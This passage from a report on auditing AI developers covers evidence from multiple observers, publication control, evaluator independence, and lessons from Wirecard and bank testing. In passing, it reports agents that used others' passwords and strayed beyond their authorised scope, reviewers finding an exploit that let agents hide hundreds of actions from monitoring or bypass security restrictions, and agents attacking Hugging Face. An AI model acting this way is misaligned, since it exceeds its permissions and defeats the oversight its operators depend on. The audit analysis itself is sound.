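El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, were more positive about Chapman's formula. They simulated two-person inspections under 48 sets of conditions. The formula's typical error ranged from zero to an underestimate of 93%, and was worst when the inspectors found few defects in common. But it was the best of the six methods they tried for deciding whether to inspect again, and better than the common practice of never reinspecting.

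An auditor can use it in the same way. In the example, the groups have found 29 of an estimated 47 flaws, or 62%. If she wanted them to find at least 70% before stopping, she should ask for another search. The formula usually overstates the share found, so a result below her target is more trustworthy than one above it. If a red team has four or more members who work separately and keep their own lists, she can also compare those lists, which is closer to the conditions in which the method has worked better.

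Ahrefors and colleagues concluded after a decade of research that most studies had evaluated the method and that people still had too little experience using it in practice. Flaws in AI systems are probably harder to count than faults in a document, because one underlying weakness can allow hundreds of different-looking attacks to succeed.

### Belief functions

A single probability does not show how much evidence is behind it. An auditor might report a 50% chance of a flaw after finding strong evidence on both sides, or before starting work. Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by letting the auditor leave part of her belief uncommitted.

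| Observer | Support for "flaw" | Support for "no flaw" | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has not started | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Found strong evidence on both sides | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Found weak evidence of safety | 0% | 40% | 60% |

The theory calls the support for a statement its belief. The statement's plausibility is its belief plus any uncommitted support, and it represents how likely the statement could be given what the observer does not know. For the observer with weak evidence of safety, a flaw has a belief of 0% but a plausibility of 60%.

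Rajendra Srivastava and Glenn Shafer applied belief functions to financial auditing in *Belief-Function Formulas for Audit Risk* (1992). They treated audit risk as the plausibility that the accounts contain a serious error, so an auditor with no evidence faces a risk of 100%, even if nothing suggests an error. This approach suits AI auditing well because it gives a developer no credit for questions nobody has examined.

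Dempster's rule combines observers by multiplying their numbers. Suppose the developer's team gives 80% support to "no flaw" and a tester gives 60% to "flaw", with the rest uncommitted. The products are:

- "no flaw": 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32
- "flaw": 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12
- uncommitted: 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08
- contradiction: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

The rule discards the contradiction and scales the rest up to 100%, which gives 62% support for "no flaw", 23% for "flaw" and 15% uncommitted. But the contradiction was the largest part, and a careful auditor would want to investigate it before combining anything.

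The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave a more extreme example. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure that it is concussion, and each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. Combining their opinions with the rule makes a tumour certain. A Bayesian who ruled out the same diagnoses would reach the same conclusion, so part of the problem is the doctors' overconfidence. Still, an auditor who uses the rule should always report how much contradiction it discarded.

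Dempster's rule also assumes that the observers' evidence is independent, so belief functions do not solve the problem of shared blind spots. The main advantage of belief functions is that they show what nobody has checked. An auditor's list of what she could not check provides much of that benefit without the theory.

### When numbers help and when they mislead

Calculations help most when the auditor can measure their inputs. The 3 / n limit, for example, is useful when testers have run many comparable trials on a known configuration. Calculations can also show that evidence is too weak to support a claim, even when people disagree about the prior probability. A set of 1,500 clean runs, for instance, is far too small to prove a failure rate below one in a million.

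These calculations are also useful for comparing options, even though nobody knows the exact figures. In the calculation about a fourth observer, a tester with a different blind spot is the better choice under a wide range of assumptions.

The final probability is much less reliable. The table below shows the remaining chance of a flaw after the same three clean reports, if each observer still misses 30% of flaws overall.

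| Chance of a shared blind spot | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 16.8% |
| 30% | 1.6% | 7.0% | 23.1% |

Reasonable people could disagree about which row and column apply to a new AI model, and the resulting estimates range from 0.1% to 23%. An auditor who reports "2.7%" without this range implies that the estimate is more precise than it is.

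Confidence in an argument also falls as more components have to hold. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a small part of an argument that a model could not help people carry out cyberattacks. This part had seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components were independent, 95% confidence in the whole part required about 99.3% confidence in each, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the whole part would fall to about 70%. They thought confidence as high as 99.3% would be very hard to justify, especially for judgements about the future. Several different arguments for the same component could make it easier.

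Barrett and colleagues found it worthwhile to have people put a number on each component, because doing so helps them notice weaknesses that they can then fix. To make the numbers reproducible, they suggest having language models play the experts in a Delphi exercise, in which a panel gives estimates and revises them over several rounds. But reproducible estimates can still be consistently wrong. If one model plays every expert, their agreement should count as little more than a single opinion.

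Some researchers propose accepting a safety claim once the calculated belief in it passes a set threshold (described in Nešić et al., 2021). A threshold can help keep standards consistent, but it also gives a developer a reason to adjust uncertain inputs until the result passes. If the threshold is 95%, a team at 94% could reach it by assuming slightly less dependence between its observers, and few readers would notice. The team should therefore fix these assumptions before it sees the results, just as it decides in advance which findings would refute a claim.

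In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), Robin Bloomfield, who worked on multi-legged arguments, and the computer scientist John Rushby treat a probability as only one of four ways to judge a safety case. The others are to check whether the argument is logically sound, to have critics challenge it, and to examine the risks that remain. Their later paper, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), proposes a simpler method for calculating confidence.

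For most AI audits, an auditor can probably offer nothing better than a range and a short explanation. After three clean reports, she might write that the chance of a serious flaw has fallen from about 20% to between 1% and 7%, depending mainly on whether all three observers would miss a flaw that leaves no trace in the model's written reasoning. The developer then knows that another test based on the model's written reasoning would add little, and that it should look for evidence that doesn't depend on that reasoning.

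## Reporting disagreement, and who can keep it out of the report

Most people will know an audit only from its published report, and the developer often has some control over what goes into it. The auditor can smooth over a disagreement between observers in her summary. The disagreement can also be lost earlier, if the contract lets the developer remove it or if the only employee who knew about it kept quiet.

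### What the report should contain

Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard structure for audit reports that covers the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. When the evidence comes from several observers, the auditor should also explain who saw what and where they disagreed. For a claim about whether agents stayed within their authorised scope, she might write:

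| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | During internal use, agents used only the passwords and systems that their task allowed |
| Configuration and dates | Models A and B with version 3 of the monitor, April 1 to September 30 |
| Who saw what | Developer's team: all logs. Outside auditor: a random tenth of the logs, support tickets and 14 interviews. Adversarial tester: model B but no logs |
| What each found | Team: no violations. Auditor: two uses of someone else's password. Tester: violations in 3 of 50 trials |
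| Unresolved disagreement | The team says the password's owner gave permission orally; the auditor found no record of it |
| Not checked | Sessions on employees' laptops, which nobody logged |
| Redactions | The developer removed the names of two internal systems, which does not affect the conclusion |
| Expiry | March 31, or earlier if agents get new tools or the monitor changes |

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports contain several of these items. METR lists the evidence it received and tries to mark each conclusion that rests on nonpublic material. In May 2026, for example, it recorded that it had seen a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report. In its March review, METR (2026) also assessed the scope of Anthropic's redactions and whether it agreed with the company's public reasons for them.

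The auditor should also name any observer who declined to give a view. Apollo Research, for example, notes in its public list of assessments that it declined to provide a formal one for Claude Opus 4.6. Without that note, people might assume that Apollo had found nothing wrong or had never looked at the model.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption behind them stops being true. For example, METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring system as it stood on or before July 21, 2026, while OpenAI was already expanding it. When they published a summary on October 22, their findings described a version of the system that was at least three months old.

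### How a joint conclusion hides a dissent

Suppose the auditor in the example sums up her report in one sentence: "The developer's team, an outside auditor and an adversarial tester agree that the risk of serious harm is low." All three might sign it, but for different reasons. The team thinks agents stay within their scope. The auditor thinks they sometimes stray, but only into systems where they can do little damage. The tester thinks they stray easily, but that the current model is too unskilled to cause much harm.

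Two of the three observers therefore doubt the claim the audit was meant to check, and nobody could tell this from the summary. The reasons will also stop holding at different times. The tester's may stop holding when the developer releases a more capable model, and the auditor's may when somebody connects the agents to the payroll system.

Disagreement can drop out of a report even if everyone is honest. Observers who have to agree on a sentence will remove whatever one of them objects to, and the sentence is likely to get vaguer as more people have to sign it. The disagreement in METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's report on automated research could easily have been lost in the same way. A press release saying "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would have been accurate but would have hidden METR's criticism of Anthropic's argument.

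The auditor can avoid this by reporting each observer's answer to each claim before any joint conclusion. An observer who dissents should write the account of her dissent herself, and the summary should mention it. The developer still needs a chance to correct mistakes, which Brundage and colleagues also recommend. The auditor should correct any date or number that the developer shows to be wrong, but if the developer merely disagrees with a finding, the auditor can print its reply next to the finding.

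### Who can stop or change publication

Developers used to have a lot of control over how outside findings were reported. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, OpenAI said it had the final say over what went into its system cards, including excerpts from evaluators' reports. As late as June 2026, METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

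More recent arrangements give evaluators more freedom, but the terms vary a lot.

| Arrangement | What the developer can do | What evaluators can reveal about it | Disagreements most likely to disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Withdraw silently; redact or anonymise its nonpublic information | Redactions that METR considers highly relevant to its conclusions | Those at a company that withdraws, and those METR considers secondary |
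| METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring | Redact sensitive information from a short public summary | Nothing about the redactions without OpenAI's agreement | Those about details, severity and fixes |
| METR at Anthropic | Require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand | Whether METR thinks the redactions were justified | Those that depend on excluded material |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Request redactions of confidential information; decline to confirm what staff say | How redactions and refusals limit Apollo's conclusions | Those that only employees know about |

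METR let each company withdraw from its Frontier Risk Report without announcement at any point before the company approved the use of its nonpublic information. A company could therefore read METR's private report on it and withdraw if it disliked the findings. Suppose five companies took part in such an exercise and METR found serious problems at two. If those two withdrew, the public would see only the three companies without serious problems and might wrongly conclude that such problems were rare. An evaluator could prevent this by announcing the participants at the start.

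METR did not let the companies approve the report. It sent them a draft a week before publication and made small changes for accuracy or to add information. It was unusually open about how it held back. It pushed back only on redactions that mattered considerably, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. METR said that its need for good working relationships had affected such decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, as long as an auditor is just as strict with weak claims that flatter the developer.

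The review of OpenAI's monitoring produced a 61-page private report and a broad public summary. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the reviewers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with a user's full permissions.

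OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. The public therefore has external evidence that the flaws existed but only internal evidence that they were fixed. OpenAI's statement also does not cover flaws that it considers outside its production safeguards. If the reviewers disagreed with OpenAI about which flaws those were, or about how serious a flaw was, they could have said so in the private report without anyone else finding out. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* notes that the pilot was never meant to provide full public transparency. The reviewers said they expected later evaluations to be more open.

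METR has much better terms at Anthropic. Infobae reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories. METR can publicly criticise those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what they conceal, so a false or self-serving redaction carries some risk for Anthropic.

Anthropic's staff can speak to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, but they cannot share customer data, details of model architecture or material protected by attorney–client privilege. The legal exception could become a problem if a company has its lawyers run the inquiry into an incident, because it may then be able to keep much of the evidence from evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

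Apollo has negotiated some protection at OpenAI too. Its terms, which thezvi quotes, allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. Transluce is more tightly restricted and cannot publish results about internal-only models, so the public would not learn from Transluce if a model used only by OpenAI's staff did badly in its tests.

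### When an employee's statement needs the company's consent

Apollo cannot publish information from its conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

There is a reasonable case for this rule, because an employee may be repeating a rumour or may know about only one part of a project. An evaluator should try to confirm the employee's claim anyway. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues close alarms without reading them. Apollo could look for alarms closed within two seconds and report the finding without OpenAI's attestation.

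But the rule filters out the kind of evidence interviews are most useful for. If the engineer says a manager told the team not to write up an incident, there may be no record for Apollo to find. OpenAI would then have to confirm something embarrassing about itself. If it refused, the public would learn that a statement was missing but not what the engineer had said. Asking for the attestation could also expose the engineer, because only a few people may have known about the incident.

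Employees also have difficulty approaching Apollo privately. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. None of the four evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

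### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information, in work that partly involved an outside evaluation organisation (The Standard, *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*). The three, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also helped investigate the attack, and before joining OpenAI had led the 2024 work on safety cases for scheming.

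KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said that the three employees had broken its policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Korbak said the company told him orally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. Balesni said he heard that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing intellectual property. Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

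The three then wrote an open letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they said they had dealt with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives, and that Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive message. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they also wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

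OpenAI responded on October 9 in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and said it agreed with the letter about preserving the ability to monitor models.

A later article in The Hans India, *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, relays a report from an unnamed publication that OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak about Astra's design. Security staff reportedly asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, were set to disappear. The researchers deny that they were behind the leak. Deleted messages might have settled the question either way,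 but people who work with sensitive information also have ordinary security reasons to use disappearing messages.

Outsiders cannot tell from this evidence who is right. OpenAI may have privacy or legal reasons to withhold details, and the researchers have an interest in defending their own conduct. Both accounts could be partly true if the three broke a rule that the company had not made clear or had not previously enforced. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such guidance would be useful whichever account is correct.

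The dismissals can weaken an audit even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. If one in five relevant employees would mention a problem, interviewing ten at random has about an 89% chance of revealing it. If fear of dismissal silences half of those who would have mentioned it, the chance falls to about 65%, and if it silences three-quarters of them, to about 40%. An auditor who hears no complaints can't tell from her notes whether fear kept employees quiet, so she should treat the absence of complaints as weaker evidence after dismissals like these.

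### Whistleblower protection

In 2024 current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter complaining that people who wanted to warn about AI risks had no whistleblower protection, as NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* recounts. California's SB 53 has since protected some of them by forbidding developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents for making certain disclosures. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

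The main weakness of SB 53 for auditing is that it doesn't list outside evaluators, such as METR and Apollo, among those to whom an employee can make a protected report. The list covers the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a person with authority over the employee, and a colleague in a similar role who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. An employee who tells the attorney general about a catastrophic danger therefore has clearer protection than one who tells an evaluator the company invited in. An engineer outside the safety teams may not have this protection at all. Much of what an auditor wants to know, such as whether a test was sloppy, also falls well short of a catastrophic danger.

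The European Union's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act through internal channels or to the authorities and, under certain conditions, people who disclose them publicly. Its protection is also uncertain for someone who talks informally with a private evaluator about a practice that may be unwise but legal.

Developers could fill this gap themselves by stating in writing that employees may discuss any safety matter with named evaluators, except for listed categories of secret information, and by promising not to ask the evaluators who said what. Anthropic's rule for the METR team comes close to the first of these commitments.

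### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic is paying Accenture to embed evaluators. According to Tom's Guide, Accenture was already Anthropic's commercial partner: they announced their partnership in December 2025 and have a joint business group. Each also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The evaluators' open letter of September 2026 argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture's arrangement seems hard to reconcile with that condition. Anthropic itself lists economic and operational independence among the qualities an outside evaluator needs.

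An audit firm's other business with a developer can matter more to the firm than the audit fee. Suppose a firm earns $2 million from an audit and $50 million a year from other work with the same developer. Even if its evaluators are honest, the firm could lose far more by upsetting the developer than by giving up the audit. Readers would need both figures to judge this.

Goodfire may have a different conflict of interest. Mowshowitz, citing The Information, writes that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's current assignment looks a lot like contract work because its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

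Refusing payment helps, but it does not make an evaluator fully independent. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that still let Anthropic review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. METR's work also depends on access that companies can withdraw. According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI compensates assessors with funding or subsidised computing, whether or not their results are favourable. This removes the most obvious incentive to report favourable results, but an evaluator may still hope for another assignment.

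Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors in either direction. Pooled funding would make an evaluator less dependent on any one developer's money, but the evaluator would still depend on the developer for access.

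### What developers can reasonably keep secret

The most convincing reason for secrecy is that a report could help someone do harm. An account of how to hide an agent's actions from monitoring could help criminals, and perhaps other agents, as a published paper helped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. This reason usually weakens once the developer has fixed the flaw. Security researchers commonly agree to wait, often for about 90 days, before publishing details, and AI evaluators could do the same.

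Developers also have trade secrets, such as model architecture and the amount of computing they use for training. Reuters has reported that they worry embedded evaluators might take this information to rivals. OpenAI had staff accompany researchers from METR and Redwood and kept the researchers' laptops on its premises. Anthropic separates the METR team working with it from the rest of METR. These precautions protect secrets without giving the company control over the evaluators' conclusions.

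Neither reason justifies hiding the fact that observers disagree. An attacker would learn little of use from the sentence "One of the three evaluators does not believe that the monitor would catch a capable agent", and a competitor would learn almost nothing. A developer who wants to remove that sentence should have to explain what harm publishing it would do.

### Reports to boards and regulators

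Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted or summarised report and giving the full version to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. This would address most of the developers' concerns, because a few people bound by confidentiality can study an exploit or a training method without making it public. They could also check whether the redactions are fair.

A board can order managers to fix a problem or delay a release. But the board is part of the company and may want to avoid the same bad publicity as the managers. The board committees that the White House accord requires should at least learn when the internal team and the outside auditor disagree. If a committee sides with the managers, the public may never learn about the disagreement.

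A regulator is better placed to protect outsiders, because it has no stake in the release and can compare several developers. It needs enough technical staff to understand the report, enough legal power to act on it, and access to the evaluators' own words. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer writes these summaries, so it could leave out an evaluator's dissent.

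Evaluators could send the full report directly to the regulator and the board when the company's managers receive it. The public version could list each unresolved disagreement, how serious each side considers it, and who has seen the evidence. In the review of OpenAI's monitoring, such a list could have shown whether the reviewers and OpenAI agreed on which flaws needed fixing, without explaining how the flaws worked.

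## How financial auditors and bank security testers handle conflicting evidence

AI auditors have few agreed rules for deciding which observer to believe. Financial auditors have had such rules for decades, and their work is similar in that they check a company's statements about itself, mostly with records the company keeps. Many banks also hire people to attack them in secret, then compare what the attackers did with what the security staff noticed. AI auditors can borrow from both practices, though the collapse of the German payments company Wirecard in 2020 shows how badly a financial audit can go wrong.

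### How auditors rank evidence

Many countries use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Auditors of companies listed in the United States instead follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The main international standard on evidence is ISA 500. Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, publishes the national version as *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500 Audit Evidence* (2023). The standard ranks evidence roughly as follows, and the last column gives the usual reasons.

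| Usually more reliable | Usually less reliable | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Information from an independent source outside the company | Information from inside the company | Outsiders have less reason to make the company look good |
| What the auditor observes herself | What somebody tells her about it | Nobody can change it on the way to her |
| A written record from the time | A later spoken account | People forget, and they learn what others want to hear |
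| An original document | A copy or scan | Copies are easier to alter |
| Internal records with effective controls | Internal records with weak controls | Errors and forgeries are harder to slip in |

The ranking has exceptions. An outsider may know little about the matter, and an expert hired by management may not be objective. The PCAOB therefore gives more weight to an outside source only if it is both knowledgeable and independent. When the company gives the auditor outside information in electronic form, the PCAOB's *AS 1105* also requires her to find out how the company received it, and to check either whether the company changed it or whether the company's controls over such information work.

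Reliable evidence can still be irrelevant. An auditor who suspects that a company has hidden some of its debts should look at unpaid invoices and at payments made after the end of the year, because checking the debts the company recorded won't reveal the hidden ones. Likewise, an AI auditor looking for unreported incidents won't find them on the developer's list of incidents.

### Asking the bank directly

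The best-known check in financial auditing is external confirmation, in which a third party such as a bank writes directly to the auditor. Under IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 505 External Confirmations* (2018), the auditor decides what to ask and whom, checks the address, and sends the request herself. She can leave the amount blank for the bank to fill in, because some people will sign a figure without checking it, but blank forms get fewer replies. If the answer arrives through the company being audited, she can ask the bank to send it again directly.

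Managers sometimes refuse to let the auditor write to a third party, often because they are in a legal dispute with it. The refusal may be a sign of fraud, so the auditor must look for evidence that their reason is genuine and try to get the information in another way. If she finds the refusal unreasonable, she has to tell the board or its equivalent and consider what it means for her opinion.

The international rules require auditors to consider confirmation but not to seek it. In a memorandum on an earlier draft, the IAASB explained that auditors cannot control whether a third party gives a useful reply. The PCAOB is stricter about cash. For financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025, its *AS 2310* requires auditors to confirm cash that third parties hold or to look directly at the third party's own records, for example by viewing the account on the bank's secure website. Thomson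 Reuters' *PCAOB Modernizes Audit Standard for Confirmation* quotes the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, as saying that it made no sense to require confirmation of money owed by customers but not of cash.

A confirmation can also be false, because customers have sometimes colluded with the companies they were asked about. The auditor must therefore consider whether the third party has a reason to mislead her. She must also avoid any electronic intermediary whose security controls the company can override.

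### Relying on the client's internal auditors

External auditors may use the work of a client's internal auditors under ISA 610, but they must first decide whether it is good enough. According to the IIA's *New International Auditing Standard to Increase External Auditors' Scrutiny of Internal Audit*, they evaluate the internal auditors' independence, competence and procedures, and whether the internal auditors work in a systematic and disciplined way. External auditors must also repeat some of the work and should rely on it less where it involves more judgement. They remain responsible for the final opinion.

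Internal auditors can work under the external auditor's supervision, an arrangement called direct assistance. IAASB's *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013) allows this where the law does. The Australian standard-setter, the AUASB, prohibits it, so countries that otherwise follow the same standard differ on how much employees can help audit their own employer.

### What an auditor must do when sources conflict

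If evidence from two sources conflicts, the auditor must do whatever further work is needed to resolve the conflict and consider how it affects the rest of the audit. Suppose the finance director says a contract ended in March, and the head of sales says it ended in June. The auditor should check the contract. If the finance director was wrong, the auditor should also reconsider what else she accepted from him.

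An auditor can't resolve conflicting evidence just by asking management for an explanation and writing it down. Under the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 14*, auditors had to find other support for management's explanations of unusual transactions, and investigate further if the answers were implausible or too vague. The international standards also require auditors to record any information that contradicts their final conclusion on an important matter, so a later reviewer can see what they set aside.

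The rules leave the hardest decisions to professional judgement, including how many sources are enough, how much extra work a conflict deserves and when a doubt has been resolved. Auditors may also consider time and cost. This flexibility is unavoidable, because no rule could cover every company, but it also lets an auditor who is afraid of losing a client accept a weak explanation.

On August 5, the IAASB (2026) proposed tighter rules on audit evidence, with comments due by December 15. Auditors would have to evaluate the reliability of information, not just consider it. AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) lists five attributes they would use: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. The rules would also bar auditors from designing their work to favour evidence that supports the company. IAASB's *Summary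 Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of the end of 2027 for the final version and early 2028 for a revised standard on confirmations.

### Who knew what about Wirecard

Wirecard processed card payments and in 2018 joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. It attributed much of its profit to partner companies in Asia and the Middle East, which supposedly handled payments where Wirecard had no licence. It said the money earned this way was in escrow accounts that a trustee managed for it.

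EY, one of the world's four largest accounting firms, had approved Wirecard's accounts every year since 2009. Others had doubted the accounts long before EY did.

| Date | Observer | What the observer had | What the observer concluded or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Financial Times | Published accounts with figures that did not seem to fit together | Questioned the accounts in a series of articles |
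| February 2016 | Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | Their own research into Wirecard's business | Accused the company of fraud and money laundering |
| Spring 2018 | Pav Gill, a senior Wirecard lawyer in Singapore | A colleague's warning, internal documents and an outside law firm's early findings | Suspected forgery and false accounting |
| January and February 2019 | Financial Times | Documents that Gill had kept | Reported the suspicions about Singapore |
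| February to April 2019 | BaFin, Germany's financial regulator | The articles and suspicious trading in the shares | Banned new bets against the shares for two months and filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists |
| April 2019 | EY | The company's books and documents about the escrow accounts | Approved the accounts for 2018 |
| October 2019 | Financial Times | Internal spreadsheets, and answers from the customers listed in them | Reported that the partner business appeared to be inflated |
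| April 2020 | KPMG, another of the four big firms, which Wirecard had hired for a special audit | Six months of access, but not enough original evidence about the partners and the accounts | Could not establish whether the reported revenue was real |
| June 2020 | EY | Word from two Philippine banks that the account documents were false | Would not approve the accounts for 2019 |

On June 18, 2020, Wirecard announced that EY could not find sufficient evidence of €1.9 billion in cash, about a quarter of the company's total assets. Four days later the company admitted that the money probably did not exist. It filed for insolvency on June 25.

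### The discrepancy that people explained away

Wirecard reported a large, profitable business that outsiders struggled to find. In March 2019, Financial Times reporters went to the address of one supposed partner in the Philippines and found the home of a retired seaman. In October, many of the customers listed for a partner in Dubai told the newspaper that they had never heard of that partner. These findings conflicted with the accounts and cast doubt on whether the business existed, though they did not prove that the cash it had supposedly earned was missing.

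Wirecard said short sellers were working with journalists to push down its share price. Short sellers did stand to gain from bad news, but that is a reason to check their claims, not to reject them. BaFin investigated the critics more vigorously than the accounts. It argued that it directly supervised only Wirecard's bank, and it had asked a private panel to examine the accounts. The panel had not finished when the company collapsed. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020.

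The escrow arrangement also explained why so much of Wirecard's money was not in its own accounts. But it made the trustee a source of evidence with a strong reason to please the company. After the collapse, the Financial Times reported that from 2016 to 2018 EY had not asked the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money to confirm it directly. EY had relied instead on documents from the trustee and Wirecard. An auditor following the ranking in ISA 500 should have given these documents little weight, because they were indirect and came from interested parties.

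KPMG's result was also easy to misread. KPMG had found no proof that the revenue was real or that it was invented. A few days before publishing KPMG's report, Wirecard announced that the investigators had found no evidence of manipulated accounts, which made a failure to get evidence sound like a clean result.

The banks finally settled the question when both said that Wirecard was not a client and that the documents were forged. One of them suspended a junior employee whose signature was on a false document, so even a letter to the right bank might have produced a false confirmation if it had reached the wrong person. EY was deceived, and it describes the affair as an elaborate fraud designed to deceive investors and auditors. Germany's audit regulator nevertheless concluded in 2023 that EY had breached its professional duties. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from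 taking on new audits of public-interest companies.

Several of EY's yearly approvals relied on documents from the same trustee, so anyone who counted each approval as separate evidence would have been far too confident.

### What AI auditors can take from financial auditing

The ranking of evidence applies to AI audits with little change. A raw transcript is better evidence than a summary, and a test the auditor runs is better than one the developer describes. The rule on conflicts is also useful, particularly the duty to check what else in the audit relies on a source that turned out to be wrong. For instance, when a developer corrects one answer about training, the auditor should recheck the other answers from the same people.

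Confirmation works only when somebody outside the developer has independent records. A cloud company could confirm how much computing power the developer bought, and a supplier of training tasks could confirm what it delivered. A company whose systems an agent may have entered could search its own logs, as Hugging Face did before it knew whose agents had attacked it. The auditor should choose these third parties and write to them herself. But many important questions have no equivalent of a bank to ask, such as whether the program that graded a model in training could see its reasoning, which nobody outside the developer knows. For these questions, the auditor has to rely on internal records and interviews and disclose that she did so.

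The test in ISA 610 would also help an AI auditor decide how far to rely on a developer's own red team. If the team reports to the manager in charge of the release, the auditor should repeat more of its attacks or choose her own.

Other parts of financial auditing are harder to copy in AI auditing. A bank balance on December 31 is a definite number, but people with the same evidence can disagree about whether a risk is "low". Financial auditors also have detailed accounting rules and a concept of materiality, meaning how large an error must be to affect the decisions of people who use the accounts. AI auditors have no agreed standard for how often an agent may leave its authorised scope.

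Brundage and colleagues argue that developers of the most advanced AI get less outside scrutiny than corporate accounts do, and they propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. The Wirecard case is a good argument for such a body, but it also shows how late one may act, since the German regulator ruled on EY almost three years after the collapse. The AI audits feasible today would probably miss deliberate fraud too, so an auditor given forged evidence may do no better than EY did.

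### Secret attacks on banks

Financial auditors mostly examine records. To find out how well a bank would cope with an attack, regulators use threat-led testing, in which hired attackers imitate criminals or foreign states known to target banks. The Bank of England has run one such programme, CBEST, since 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. An EU law on the digital resilience of financial firms now requires the more important firms to undergo these tests, usually at least every three years.

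Under TIBER-EU, each group knows and does different things:

- A threat intelligence firm studies who might attack the bank and how, and writes realistic scenarios.
- The red team, the attackers, uses these scenarios against the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks.
- The blue team consists of the bank's defenders, who are not told about the test.
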